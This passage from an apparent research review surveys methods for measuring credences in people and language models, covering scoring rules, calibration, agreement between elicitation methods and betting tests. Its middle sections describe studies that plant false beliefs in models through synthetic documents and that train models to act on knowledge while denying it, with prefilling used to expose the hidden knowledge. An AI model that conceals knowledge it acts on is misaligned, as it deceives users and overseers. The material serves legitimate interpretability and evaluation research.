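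Grading errors distort the results too, especially for accurate models. If a model is right 95% of the time and says so, but the grader rejects one in ten right answers, its measured accuracy will be 85.5% and it will seem overconfident by 9.5 percentage points. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatic grades and found five errors. In all five, the software had rejected a correct mathematical answer because of its formatting. In Bhandari and colleagues' study, the software compared answers with a reference text, so it marked requests for clarification as wrong. Models made such requests much more often on PopQA, which has many ambiguous questions about obscure people and things. Mahaut and colleagues point out that PopQA lists several acceptable phrasings of each answer, which reduces the risk of rejecting a right one.

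The choice of questions can make people look overconfident or hide real overconfidence. Suppose someone is right about 80% of the questions they ordinarily meet and has a credence of 0.8 in each answer. If a researcher selects the questions that most often mislead people, that person's accuracy will fall while their confidence stays at 0.8. Critics in the 1990s blamed this kind of selection for much of the overconfidence that psychologists had found, though Harvey reports that some remained when researchers corrected for it. In *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, Dorst (2020) argues that a calibration gap can be evidence of irrational overconfidence only under controlled conditions. Humanity's Last Exam is an extreme case because its organisers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. High calibration errors on it are a poor guide to how well calibrated those models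 would be on ordinary questions.

Mixing easy and hard questions can also make confidence seem to predict success on individual questions when it only reflects their difficulty. Budescu and Johnson found this in data from a basketball experiment in which people stated their confidence before each shot, from several distances. When the researchers pooled all distances, higher confidence went with more successful shots. In one of the two studies, this relationship disappeared once they accounted for distance and differences between people. The players' confidence reflected how far they were from the basket, but it did not detectably improve predictions of whether a particular shot would go in once distance was known.

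## Tests where the right credence is itself known

A calibration test can't distinguish an overconfident subject from a method that exaggerates confidence, because the researcher knows only whether each claim is true. Some experiments solve this by setting the subject's credence to a known value. If the subject has a credence of 0.8 and the method returns 0.7, the method is off by 0.1, whether or not the claim is true. A researcher can measure the reporting function g directly by repeating this at several values.

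An experimenter can tell people the odds and assume they accept them, give a language model evidence and assume it reasons correctly, or train a belief into a model and assume the training worked.

### Measuring the reporting function with dice

Economists often pay people for their reports according to a scoring rule. Under one version of the quadratic scoring rule, someone who reports R percent earns 200R − R² points if the statement is true and 10,000 − R² points if it is false. A report of 80 earns 9,600 or 3,600 points, and a report of 50 earns 7,500 either way. Honest reports earn the most on average, as they do under the Brier score. But many people will accept a lower average in return for less risk, and they can reduce their risk by reporting a number closer to 50, so someone with a credence of 0.8 may report 70.

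Dice can show how far each person's reports differ from their beliefs. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, had 21 people look at series of 20 coin tosses and judge whether each coin was fair or tended to repeat its last result. The participants then chose between gambles that had the scoring rule's payoffs but chances set by a ten-sided die. If someone facing a known chance of 80% chose the gamble that matched a report of 70, that person's reports of 70 about the coins were read as 80. The researchers did this for nine chances, from 10% to 90%, and joined the points with straight lines.

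An invented example shows the calculation. One person gives these reports about dice:

| Known chance | Report |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 |

Under the same scoring rule, this person reports 0.63 for the claim that it snowed in Amsterdam in March 1861. That is halfway between 0.56 and 0.70, so the inferred credence is halfway between 0.6 and 0.8:

b = 0.6 + 0.2 × (0.63 − 0.56) / (0.70 − 0.56) = 0.7

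The researcher doesn't need to know whether it snowed, but the correction magnifies noise. In this part of the scale, the report rises by only 0.14 when the chance rises by 0.20, so an error of 0.07 in the report changes the inferred credence by 0.10.

The calculation fails where g is flat or falls. Sonnemans and Offerman used the midpoint of any flat stretch, and they excluded three people whose reports sometimes fell as the known chance rose. Flat stretches were common in a larger study, *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009). Participants made 100 judgments about where a share price would end the year, given a graph of its first six months, and then 20 judgments about the roll of two ten-sided dice. For the dice, where the chances were known, the 93 participants reported exactly 50% in 15.3% of their judgments, when the correct rate was 5%. If someone's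 g is flat at 50%, a report of 50% shows only that their credence lies somewhere in the flat stretch.

In the coin experiment, the correction moved reports by an average of only 3.6 percentage points, and not in any consistent direction. The average reported probability that a coin was unfair was 60.8% before correction and 60.3% after it, while the tosses warranted only 45.9%. So the participants really did overestimate the probability that a coin was unfair, and the scoring rule hadn't created the error.

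The correction assumes that people have the same g for dice as for everything else. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may report a probability closer to 50% on the snow question than on a dice question, even with the same credence in both, and the corrected figure would then be too close to 50%. In *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences*, Chambers, Healy and Lambert instead show theoretically how to calculate the belief from the report for two standard families of risk preferences. This requires assuming that the person's preferences belong to one of those families, whereas the dice method measures each person's behavior.

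### When explaining the incentives makes reports worse

Another approach is to design a payment under which honest reporting is best for almost everyone, so that no correction is needed. The binarized scoring rule does this by paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize. In theory, their attitudes to risk make no difference, since everyone should want the best chance of winning.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with known probabilities. In each of ten rounds, they told participants the chance that a red urn, rather than a blue one, had been selected, such as 8 in 10. They then asked for the probability of red. A participant who reported q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. When the chance of red is 0.8, an honest report wins 84% of the time:

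0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84

A report of 0.7 wins 83% of the time, so honesty is best, but only just.

The instructions told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. Three groups of about 60 people differed in what else they knew. The table shows how often participants reported anything other than the probability they had just been given.

| Information about the incentives | All probabilities | Probabilities other than 50% |
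|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning for each report and each urn | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Half of the people who saw no figures reported the given probability in every round, compared with 15% of those who saw the full figures. Errors in the fully informed group averaged 17 percentage points and leaned towards 50%. When the known chance of red is 0.8, reporting 0.7 instead lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red but raises it by 15 if the urn is blue. This looks worthwhile to anyone who overlooks that red is four times as likely. Some participants said they chose 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it was.

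The calculator removed the lean towards 50%, which suggests that part of the problem was that people had trouble combining the two chances. A fourth group saw its chances of winning only in the feedback after each round, and its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. For probabilities other than 50%, however, more of this increase came from reports shifted towards the nearer end of the scale, which hedging can't explain, than from reports shifted towards the middle.

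The distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on gender and competition, again with and without figures for the incentives. Without the figures, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original study, but with them the reports showed no gender gap in confidence.

A reporting function is therefore specific to a person and an experiment, so a correction estimated under one set of instructions may be wrong for reports collected under another. The same three economists concluded in a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage honest reports, so the problem isn't limited to one payment rule.

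The distortion also affects beliefs that people have to work out, not just figures like "8 in 10" that they repeat back to an experimenter. Danz and colleagues asked for new probabilities after participants had seen one and then two balls drawn from the selected urn. Where the correct answer was some way from both 50% and the ends of the scale, 11.6% of reports from the fully informed group were exactly 50%, against 2.9% from the group without figures. But nobody can tell which individual reports were dishonest in these later judgments, because participants may have sincerely believed their wrong answers. Except when the draws settled the matter completely, they gave the exact Bayesian answer only 6.9% of the time.

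### Exact posteriors for language models

Repetition is a bigger problem with language models, because a model can simply copy the odds when the prompt states them. Dixon's artificial scenarios avoid this, because the model has to infer the probability of each state from the evidence. The correct probability given that evidence is called the state's posterior.

Getting a comparable number from the model took three steps, which Dixon illustrates with a medical example. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.45 to the phrase "urgent review", 0.15 to "immediate escalation", 0.25 to "routine follow-up", 0.10 to "insufficient information" and 0.05 to everything else. The first two phrases express the same state, so adding their probabilities gives 0.60 for "urgent". If a reworded prompt changed them to 0.20 and 0.40, the total would still be 0.60. The next step leaves out the 0.05 for irrelevant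 responses and rescales the rest, which raises "urgent" to 0.60/0.95, or 0.63.

The first two steps are Keeling and Street's normalised principle. Dixon makes it testable by adding a third step, a correction fitted on scenarios with known posteriors. The correction is linear in the log ratios between the states' probabilities. With two states, it might halve the log-odds, so a raw probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) would become 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1).

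For each of the two models, Dixon fitted the correction on 240 scenarios and tested it on 100 others. The model chose between three fixed codes, which took up almost all of the probability, so these scenarios hardly tested the grouping of phrases. The corrected probabilities came close to the exact posteriors, with an average Jensen–Shannon error just under 0.04 in both models, where 0 means identical distributions. Dixon used another 100 scenarios to set an error margin meant to cover 90% of new cases. It covered 94% for one model and 90% for the other.

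The raw probabilities were a poor guide to how uncertain the model should have been. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. It is low for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and higher for 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01, although both favour the same state. Across the test scenarios, the correlation between the entropy of the raw probabilities and that of the exact posteriors was about zero. After correction, it was 0.74.

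The correction is the same for every scenario, so it can't have added information about any particular one. The raw probabilities must have contained useful information that their entropy didn't capture, such as which state came second and by how much. But the correction may also reflect general facts about the scenarios. If evidence for one state was usually weaker than evidence for another, the correction could assign more uncertainty whenever the model favoured the first state.

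The raw log-ratios changed roughly 1.8 times as much as the exact ones, or more, which means that the models' probabilities were generally too extreme. Individual scenarios also typically fell more than 7 units from the fitted line on the logarithmic scale, equivalent to multiplying or dividing the odds by over 1,000. Running each scenario five times and averaging would have removed less than 2% of the squared error in the final estimates, because almost all of that error was the same on every run.

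#### Reading a belief or repairing it

These results show that a researcher can estimate the correct posterior from a model's token probabilities. That estimate may not be the model's credence, because the correction, like recalibration, can also remove errors in the model's own reasoning.

In the coin experiment, participants thought on average that a coin had a 60% chance of being unfair, when the tosses warranted 46%. If the researchers had fitted their correction to the Bayesian answers instead of the dice, it would have pulled 60% towards 46% and hidden the error they were studying. Fitting to exact posteriors recovers g only if the subject reasons perfectly. Dice avoid this problem because the subject has nothing to work out.

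Dixon disclaims access to a model's "true belief" and describes the correction as a way to estimate the posterior, not a hidden state of the model. Someone studying belief could instead fit the correction on scenarios that state the chances in varied forms, such as counts of balls in an urn, and then apply it to scenarios that need real inference. A gap that remained in the harder scenarios would be better evidence of an error in the model's reasoning. This would still require assuming, as the dice method does, that g is the same in both kinds of scenario.

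### Planting a belief

With language models, experimenters can also try to choose what the model believes. Suppose training convinces a model that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A method that reads the model's credence should then score the false claim near 1, while a method that tracks the truth should score it near 0. Ordinary factual questions rarely distinguish these methods, because capable models mostly believe what is true.

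Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, normally one at a time. They compared three techniques:

- a persuasive description of the false claim in the prompt;
- a direct edit to the parts of the model associated with the fact;
- further training on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

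They then looked for signs that the model believed the false claims. For the cake claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven or to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A second model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one. Direct edits did poorly, but prompting and training on documents each led the model to use most of the false claims in tasks like these.

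Slocum and colleagues tested whether the models would keep to the false claim when told to answer from first principles, and when another model argued against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave it up, while models trained on documents mostly defended it. In probes of the activations, claims planted by documents usually resembled true statements, unlike claims planted by prompts.

Training on documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. One model, trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

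#### The problem of circularity

That model's credence in the inverse cube law is unclear, because its physics answers suggest a high credence but its critique suggests a low one. Suppose a researcher tries a new probe on the model and gets 0.3. The probe is wrong if the planting succeeded, but it may be right if the planting partly failed. The researcher can't tell which without knowing the model's credence, which is what the probe was supposed to measure.

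A researcher can partly avoid this problem by checking the planting with a different kind of evidence from the kind being tested. For example, they could use the smart-oven code to confirm that the model believes the cake claim, and then test whether its stated confidence is high. It also helps to ask an untouched copy of the model the same questions, because any difference between the copies must then come from the planting or from chance. Slocum and colleagues found that, for some recent events, the untouched model already tended to favour the false version because the true events had been surprising.

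Behavior alone is not conclusive, however. Prompted models used the false claims in practical tasks, but Slocum and colleagues conclude from the arguments and the probes that these models didn't really believe them. A sceptic could reply that the models did believe the claims until someone argued them out of it, as happens with people.

Training can also make what a model says differ from the knowledge it acts on. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on knowledge but deny having it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. In the earlier notation, the training aimed to fix both b and g, with a high credence and a low report. A direct question should fail on such a model, and a good method should reveal the knowledge despite the denial. The most effective technique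 was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue it. But the evidence that the model has the knowledge is its behavior in other conversations, so this test depends on the same kind of behavioral check.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained so-called quirky models to answer wrongly in certain contexts, which raises the opposite question of whether a belief survived training that changed the answers. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), probes could recover the right answers from the activations even when the output was wrong. The probe results alone don't establish that the models still believed those answers, because a probe fitted to correct answers may find information that the model holds but no longer treats as true.

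#### Using the training data as the standard

The other partial solution is to work out the right credence from the model's training text, without querying the model. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) uses facts from Wikidata, a public database, to build a test in which an ideal Bayesian reasoner's probabilities can be calculated exactly, then compares them with an edited model's probabilities. The ideal probabilities can take intermediate values, unlike the target for a planted claim, which the model is simply meant to believe. The paper also lists as an open problem in model editing whether language models should be treated as having editable beliefs at all.

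A small invented example shows how training data could fix a credence, and what else is needed. A model reads ten documents about a fictional person. Seven say that she is an architect and three that she is a painter. Assume that exactly one is right, that both were equally likely beforehand, and that the documents make mistakes independently. If each document is right with probability 0.6, the odds that she is an architect are

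(0.6/0.4)^(7 − 3) = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1

That is a credence of about 0.84. If each document is right with probability 0.9, the odds are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, and the credence is above 0.999. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give "architect" a probability of 0.7.

The same ten documents therefore support very different credences, depending on how reliable they are. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when claims conflict, which one a model accepts depends partly on how often each appears and partly on how trustworthy the sources look. A researcher who assumes the wrong reliability could mistake a reasonable credence for an error in the method.

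Some predictions hold for any reliability above one half. If five documents say "architect" and five say "painter", the credence in "architect" should be 0.5. It should rise when the split changes to six against four in favor of "architect", and again at seven against three. A researcher could train a separate copy of a model on each set of documents and check whether a method's scores rise in the same order. If they didn't, the method might be at fault, or the model might not have learned from the documents as the calculation assumes.

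## Agreement between independent elicitation methods

Researchers can check a method against known odds or planted beliefs only for claims that an experimenter has prepared. For other claims, they can compare methods with one another. Suppose a model states 80% confidence that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, gives "True" a probability of 0.8 when asked whether he did, and names him in 80 of 100 answers when asked who directed it. If the three methods err for unrelated reasons, they are unlikely to err by the same amount, so the best explanation of the match is that the model's credence is about 0.8.

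### Why agreement is evidence

Philosophers of science call this a robustness argument, although "robustness" means something different in rewording tests. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, contrasts such arguments with chains of reasoning. An argument of ten steps, each with a 5% chance of error, has a 60% chance of having no errors. But if three independent routes lead to a conclusion and each has a 10% chance of failing, all three fail only once in 1,000 cases. Wimsatt points out that the conclusion is then more secure than its strongest single support.

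*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) uses the likelihood ratio to show how support from several methods combines. This ratio is the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds in Bayes' rule. Suppose a method returns a high score 80% of the time when a model believes a claim and 20% of the time when it doesn't. A high score then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. If three such methods err independently and all return high scores, their ratios multiply to 64. Starting from even odds, one high score raises the probability of belief to 0.80, and three raise it to 0.98. If the three methods always make the same errors, three high scores raise it only to 0.80.

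Methods that share even one step can all make the same error. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty published six kinds of evidence that DNA passes traits between certain bacteria. Critics replied that all six tests used samples purified in the same way, and that these samples might contain enough protein to produce the effect. The conclusion was right, but the six tests supported it less strongly than they seemed to. Biologists later used several kinds of microscopy to study the mesosome, a supposed bacterial organ. Most scientists now think that preparing the samples created it.

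Using unrelated equipment doesn't guarantee independence either. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder in which half of the suspects come from La Jolla. Of these, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the other suspects in each case. A blond hair or a drop of type A blood at the scene would, alone, raise the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so finding both lowers that probability from one half to one third. The likelihood ratios multiply only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, which researchers can rarely confirm.

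Keeling and Street argue that the weaknesses of stated confidence, sampling and token probabilities are interdependent, because all three rely on the probabilities that a language model assigns to its next token. If the answer is a single token, the share of "True" answers approaches the token probability of "True" as the sample grows. Sampling and token probabilities would therefore agree perfectly at every temperature, even though changing the temperature changes both scores but presumably not the model's credence.

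Stated confidence is less closely tied to the other two because it comes from a different prompt. A model could have little confidence in its answer and still give "95%" a high probability when asked how sure it is. But training could have biased the model towards certain kinds of claim, which would affect its responses to both prompts.

### What correlations can and cannot reveal

Researchers usually compare methods over many claims and calculate a correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they have no such relationship. Noise lowers it, an effect called attenuation:

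observed correlation = correlation without noise × √(R₁ × R₂)

If two methods have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, the observed correlation between their results can't exceed √(R₁R₂), even if both methods measure exactly the same thing. For reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64, the limit is 0.72.

A low correlation between two methods may mean only that the methods are noisy, which a researcher can check by repeating a measurement. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence correlated at only 0.23 with the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. When the model rated the same answers again, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63. If 0.63 is the reliability of stated confidence and the log-probabilities are free of noise, the corrected correlation is 0.23/√0.63, or 0.29, so noise explains little of the disagreement.

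With three methods, a researcher can go further and estimate how good each one is. Suppose the methods share one common factor and their errors are independent. Each pairwise correlation is then the product of the two methods' correlations with the factor, which are a₁, a₂ and a₃ below:

- a₁ × a₂ = 0.56
- a₁ × a₃ = 0.48
- a₂ × a₃ = 0.42

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.8, a₂ is 0.7 and a₃ is 0.6. Two methods would not be enough, because they would give one equation with two unknowns.

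Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in three formats, and the pairwise correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. A single common factor with independent errors cannot produce these correlations, because their product is negative.

Even when there is a solution, the common factor is whatever the methods share, and this need not be the credence. Suppose two methods both return the credence plus a bias plus noise. The bias could be a tendency to give higher scores to claims on familiar topics. If the scores are rescaled so that the credence has a variance of 1 across claims, the shared bias also has a variance of 1, and each method has separate noise with a variance of 0.5, then

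correlation between the methods = (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.80

correlation of each method with the credence = 1/√2.5 = 0.63

The table compares this case with two others.

| | Correlation between methods | Correlation of each with the credence |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods have the same bias | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Each method has its own, unrelated bias | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Same bias, but the credence is equal for all claims | 0.67 | None |

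The methods in the first two rows are equally good measures of credence, but the pair with the same bias agrees twice as well. In the last row, the methods agree fairly well even though there are no differences in credence to detect.

The three-method calculation doesn't detect a bias that the methods share. Three methods with the same bias would all correlate with each other at 0.80, and the formula would give each a correlation of 0.89 with the common factor. A fourth method of the same kind would just add more correlations of 0.80, which fit a single factor perfectly.

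The shared bias also limits how much a researcher can gain by combining methods. Averaging two methods with unrelated biases raises the correlation with the credence from 0.63 to 0.76, and averaging more such methods brings it closer to 1. When the methods share a bias, averaging two raises the correlation only to 0.67, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.71.

### Measuring rival traits

Two methods can agree because they share a bias. To detect this in psychological measurement, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits with each of several methods, then examining all the correlations together. If two methods agree only because of a shared bias, they should also show correlations between largely unrelated traits.

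One of their examples used data from 1934 on schoolchildren. Classmates rated each child's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Classmates' ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but their ratings of a trait correlated with the test of that trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings apparently reflected a general impression of each child.

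For credence, two obvious rivals are how familiar the topic is and how desirable it would be for the claim to be true. A researcher could ask a model for all three, once as a stated number and once through the token probability of "Yes" in answer to questions such as "Is this topic widely discussed?" and "Would it be good if this were true?" The results might look like this (the figures are invented, and those in parentheses are reliabilities):

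| | Credence, stated | Familiarity, stated | Desirability, stated | Credence, token | Familiarity, token | Desirability, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence, stated | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Familiarity, stated | 0.65 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Desirability, stated | 0.40 | 0.30 | (0.85) | | | |
| Credence, token | **0.55** | 0.50 | 0.20 | (0.85) | | |
| Familiarity, token | 0.45 | **0.60** | 0.15 | 0.60 | (0.85) | |
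| Desirability, token | 0.20 | 0.15 | **0.50** | 0.30 | 0.25 | (0.80) |

The figures in bold are correlations between two measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske require these to be well above zero, and for credence the figure is 0.55. That is evidence of convergent validity. They add three requirements for discriminant validity:

- The 0.55 should exceed the correlations between credence by one method and a different trait by the other. It does, but the highest of these is 0.50.
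- It should also exceed the correlations between credence and a different trait by the same method. It doesn't, because stated credence correlates with stated familiarity at 0.65, and the token measures of the two traits correlate at 0.60.
- The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher compares. They are, since credence and familiarity always have the strongest link.

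The full matrix shows that the two methods may largely agree about familiarity, although the 0.55 alone would suggest that they agree reasonably well about credence. The two traits could also be related in the model itself, if it tends to believe claims on topics it knows well.

Better-chosen claims would help separate these explanations. "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and "Coppola directed *Fight Club*" are about equally familiar as topics, but a well-informed model should have very different credences in them. In a list with many such pairs, familiarity and credence will be barely related, and a method that responds to the film's fame will give both claims in a pair the same score. Pairs such as "this drug is safe" and "this drug is dangerous" could help separate desirability from credence in the same way. For this reason, Campbell and Fiske recommend including traits that should be independent.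 They also warn that discriminant validity is never complete, because a measure may still overlap with a trait nobody thought to include.

Several researchers have used the matrix or its criteria on language models, though not for credences. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two personality questionnaires. It required the correlation between their scores for the same trait to exceed the correlations between different traits by more than 0.40 on average. However, a bias in how models answer questionnaires could affect both sets of scores. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability (agreement between very similar methods) and validity (agreement between very different methods) as two ends of a continuum. Agreement between two questionnaires falls some way towards the reliability end.

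The same is true of *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), which proposes direct, paraphrased and translated questions as the methods. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the criteria to 56 benchmarks and examines whether those meant to measure the same ability rank models in a similar order.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does more to keep its two measures independent. It compares models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of 2,500 of their responses. The main ratings come from people, because model judges might share biases with the models they rate. Where the study uses model judges, none rates a model from its own provider.

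### Stated, sampled and internal confidence

Ghosh and colleagues made the most direct comparison of confidence methods. In the Qwen models they tested, stated confidence and probe scores had a rank correlation of only 0.086 across all test questions. Probes and sampling consistency agreed moderately in most combinations of model and question type.

Noise is unlikely to explain why the correlation is as low as 0.086. Even if stated confidence had a reliability of only 0.25 and the probe had no noise, correcting for noise would raise the correlation only to 0.17.

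The correlation rose to 0.83 after Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated the scores separately for each question type, but this increase is not evidence of underlying agreement between the methods. If a model gets 10% of one type right and 60% of another, recalibration gives it low scores from both methods on the first type and high scores on the second. The scores then correlate overall even if they are unrelated within each type. Ghosh and colleagues accept that differences in difficulty produced most of the increase.

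The agreement between probes and sampling is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had trained the probes to predict whether repeated answers would disagree. A successful probe therefore had to agree with sampling. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, notes that scientists often calibrate a new technique against an old one, after which agreement between them is no longer independent support.

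The probes might also have relied on the topic of the question, since a classifier that saw only the question's words usually matched them on factual recall at the layers where the probes first became informative. Averaging the published AUROCs at the probes' best layers gives 0.88 for the probes and 0.81 for the word classifier on factual recall, and 0.79 and 0.64 on mathematics. This comparison somewhat favours the probes, because it uses the best of 21 layers. Still, the gap on mathematics suggests that the probes detected something about the model's likely answers that the question's words did not reveal. On factual recall, most of what the probes detected was available from the question.

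Two methods can be equally useful and still disagree. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) studied two models that translated English into five languages. Stated confidence and measures based on token probabilities performed similarly overall, but they correlated with each other weakly or not at all. For example, if two scores each correlate at 0.3 with translation quality and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at only 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09.

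Correlations also miss differences in level. Two methods would correlate perfectly even if one always returned a score 0.4 lower than the other. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that five models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their average token probability for the same questions.

### When methods disagree

Stegenga's main objection to robustness arguments is that independent techniques seldom agree. Scientists need guidance most when their results conflict, and an argument from agreement can't be used then. Results from different techniques can also be hard to compare. For example, a researcher has to decide what number "fairly confident" stands for before comparing it with a token probability of 0.8.

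Campbell and Fiske are more optimistic about disagreement between methods, which they think can lead researchers to a better concept of what they are measuring. They suggest considering whether one or both methods have failed, or whether the trait is not a single thing. For credences, it is also worth checking whether the methods were meant to measure the same thing.

#### One method is wrong

Disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong. Calibration doesn't reliably settle this, because an accurate reading of an overconfident model will look badly calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking of stated confidence and token probabilities can reverse depending on how the two are measured, even when the answers are the same. Claims with known or planted credences are a better guide. The matrix can also help, because a method that fails to measure credence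 may correlate strongly with something else, such as familiarity.

#### The targets differ

Suppose a researcher asks a model many times to name a film that Fincher directed. The model answers *Fight Club* 40% of the time and states 99% confidence that this answer is right. These figures don't conflict, because the question has several correct answers and the 40% share is therefore not the model's credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. If the researcher instead asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, both methods would measure credence in the same proposition.

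#### There is no single number

The model may also lack a precise credence. A novice who knows nothing about two football teams and an expert who has studied both and found them equal might each give either team a 50% chance of winning. The theory of imprecise probabilities represents the difference between their states of mind with intervals, so the expert might have a credence of 0.48 to 0.52 and the novice one of 0.1 to 0.9.

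Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, asked models for intervals directly. For each possible answer, the model had to give the smallest probability it considered plausible and the largest it considered defensible. For one answer, the width of the interval measures the imprecision. For a whole question, they used an upper limit on the imprecision:

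imprecision ≤ 1 − sum of the lower probabilities

If the lower probabilities are 0.5 for Fincher, 0.1 for Coppola and 0.1 for Tarantino, the limit is 0.3.

To test whether intervals add anything, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini strings of letters and their transformed versions, from which it had to work out the rule and apply it to a new string. They randomly changed some letters to lower case to create uncertainty that more examples could not remove, and varied the number of examples to change how much information the model had about the rule. As the random changes became more frequent, the uncertainty in the model's ordinary stated confidence rose, but the imprecision from its intervals stayed about the same. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and its imprecision fell, but its ordinary stated uncertainty did not. The intervals thus distinguished a lack of information from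 randomness, which a single number could not do.

On ordinary questions, the benefit of intervals depended on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, intervals separated right answers from wrong ones 4 to 5 AUROC points better than stated confidence did on all three question sets. With GPT-5, the two methods were within about 1 point of each other.

Yang and colleagues also compared the models' chosen answers with several decision rules. The choices best matched a cautious rule that picks the answer whose probability interval has the highest lower bound. If one answer has an interval of 0.4 to 0.5 and another has 0.2 to 0.8, this rule picks the first, even though the second has a higher midpoint.

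If a model's credence in a claim is the interval from 0.4 to 0.8, one method may return 0.45 and another 0.75 without either being wrong. But a wide enough interval would explain away any disagreement. One of Yang and colleagues' techniques carries this risk because it runs a model several times, or uses several models, and takes the lowest and highest probabilities as the ends of the interval. Noise in the results would then make a precise credence look imprecise.

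A fairer test would be to ask a model for intervals on many claims, then measure how much other methods disagree on each one. If imprecision causes the disagreement, it should be largest where the intervals are widest. The researcher would need to compare claims whose intervals have similar midpoints, since scores have more room to differ in the middle of the scale than near 0 or 1. If the methods disagreed just as much on claims with narrow intervals, imprecise credences would be a poor explanation, unless the stated intervals were unreliable.

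## Agreement between stated credences and decisions

Decisions are an especially relevant check on stated credences because, on many accounts, the role of a credence is to guide action. If someone reported a credence of 0.9 in rain but kept leaving their umbrella at home, we would doubt that they expected rain. Smolin and Wilder cite a strong version of this idea, interpretationism. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if its actions fit well enough with the hypothesis that it is rational and has them, so agreement with actions is more than a proxy for having those beliefs.

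Economists who study people look at choices for a more practical reason, which is that nobody can observe a belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews by Karl Schlag and co-workers (2015) and Gary Charness and co-workers (2021) that stress how hard this makes it to validate a measure of belief. Researchers therefore often judge a method by how well its results predict actions. Asking people for a belief can change what they do next, but a language model can give its probability and make its decision in separate conversations, so neither answer affects the other.

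Choices depend on preferences as well as beliefs. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home may expect rain and not mind getting wet. Researchers can set the payoffs and assume that a model tries to maximise them, or they can assume nothing about its preferences and look for choices that no preferences would explain.

### Bets and penalties

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) had seven models bet on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They first obtained each model's probability, either as a stated number or from the token probabilities of "T" and "F". In a separate prompt, they gave the model the market's probability and told it to form its own estimate and bet accordingly.

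If the model's probability p is above the market's probability m, it should bet on Yes. For a bettor with logarithmic utility, the best fraction of its money to stake is

stake on Yes = (p − m) / (1 − m)

With a market probability of 0.454, a model whose own probability is 0.554 should stake 18.3% of its money.

Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin. But on the Metaculus questions, each model bet on the side implied by its earlier probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the other side in a majority of cases. The directions of the bets under two different utility functions correlated at about 0.85 to 0.90, so the bets were not random.

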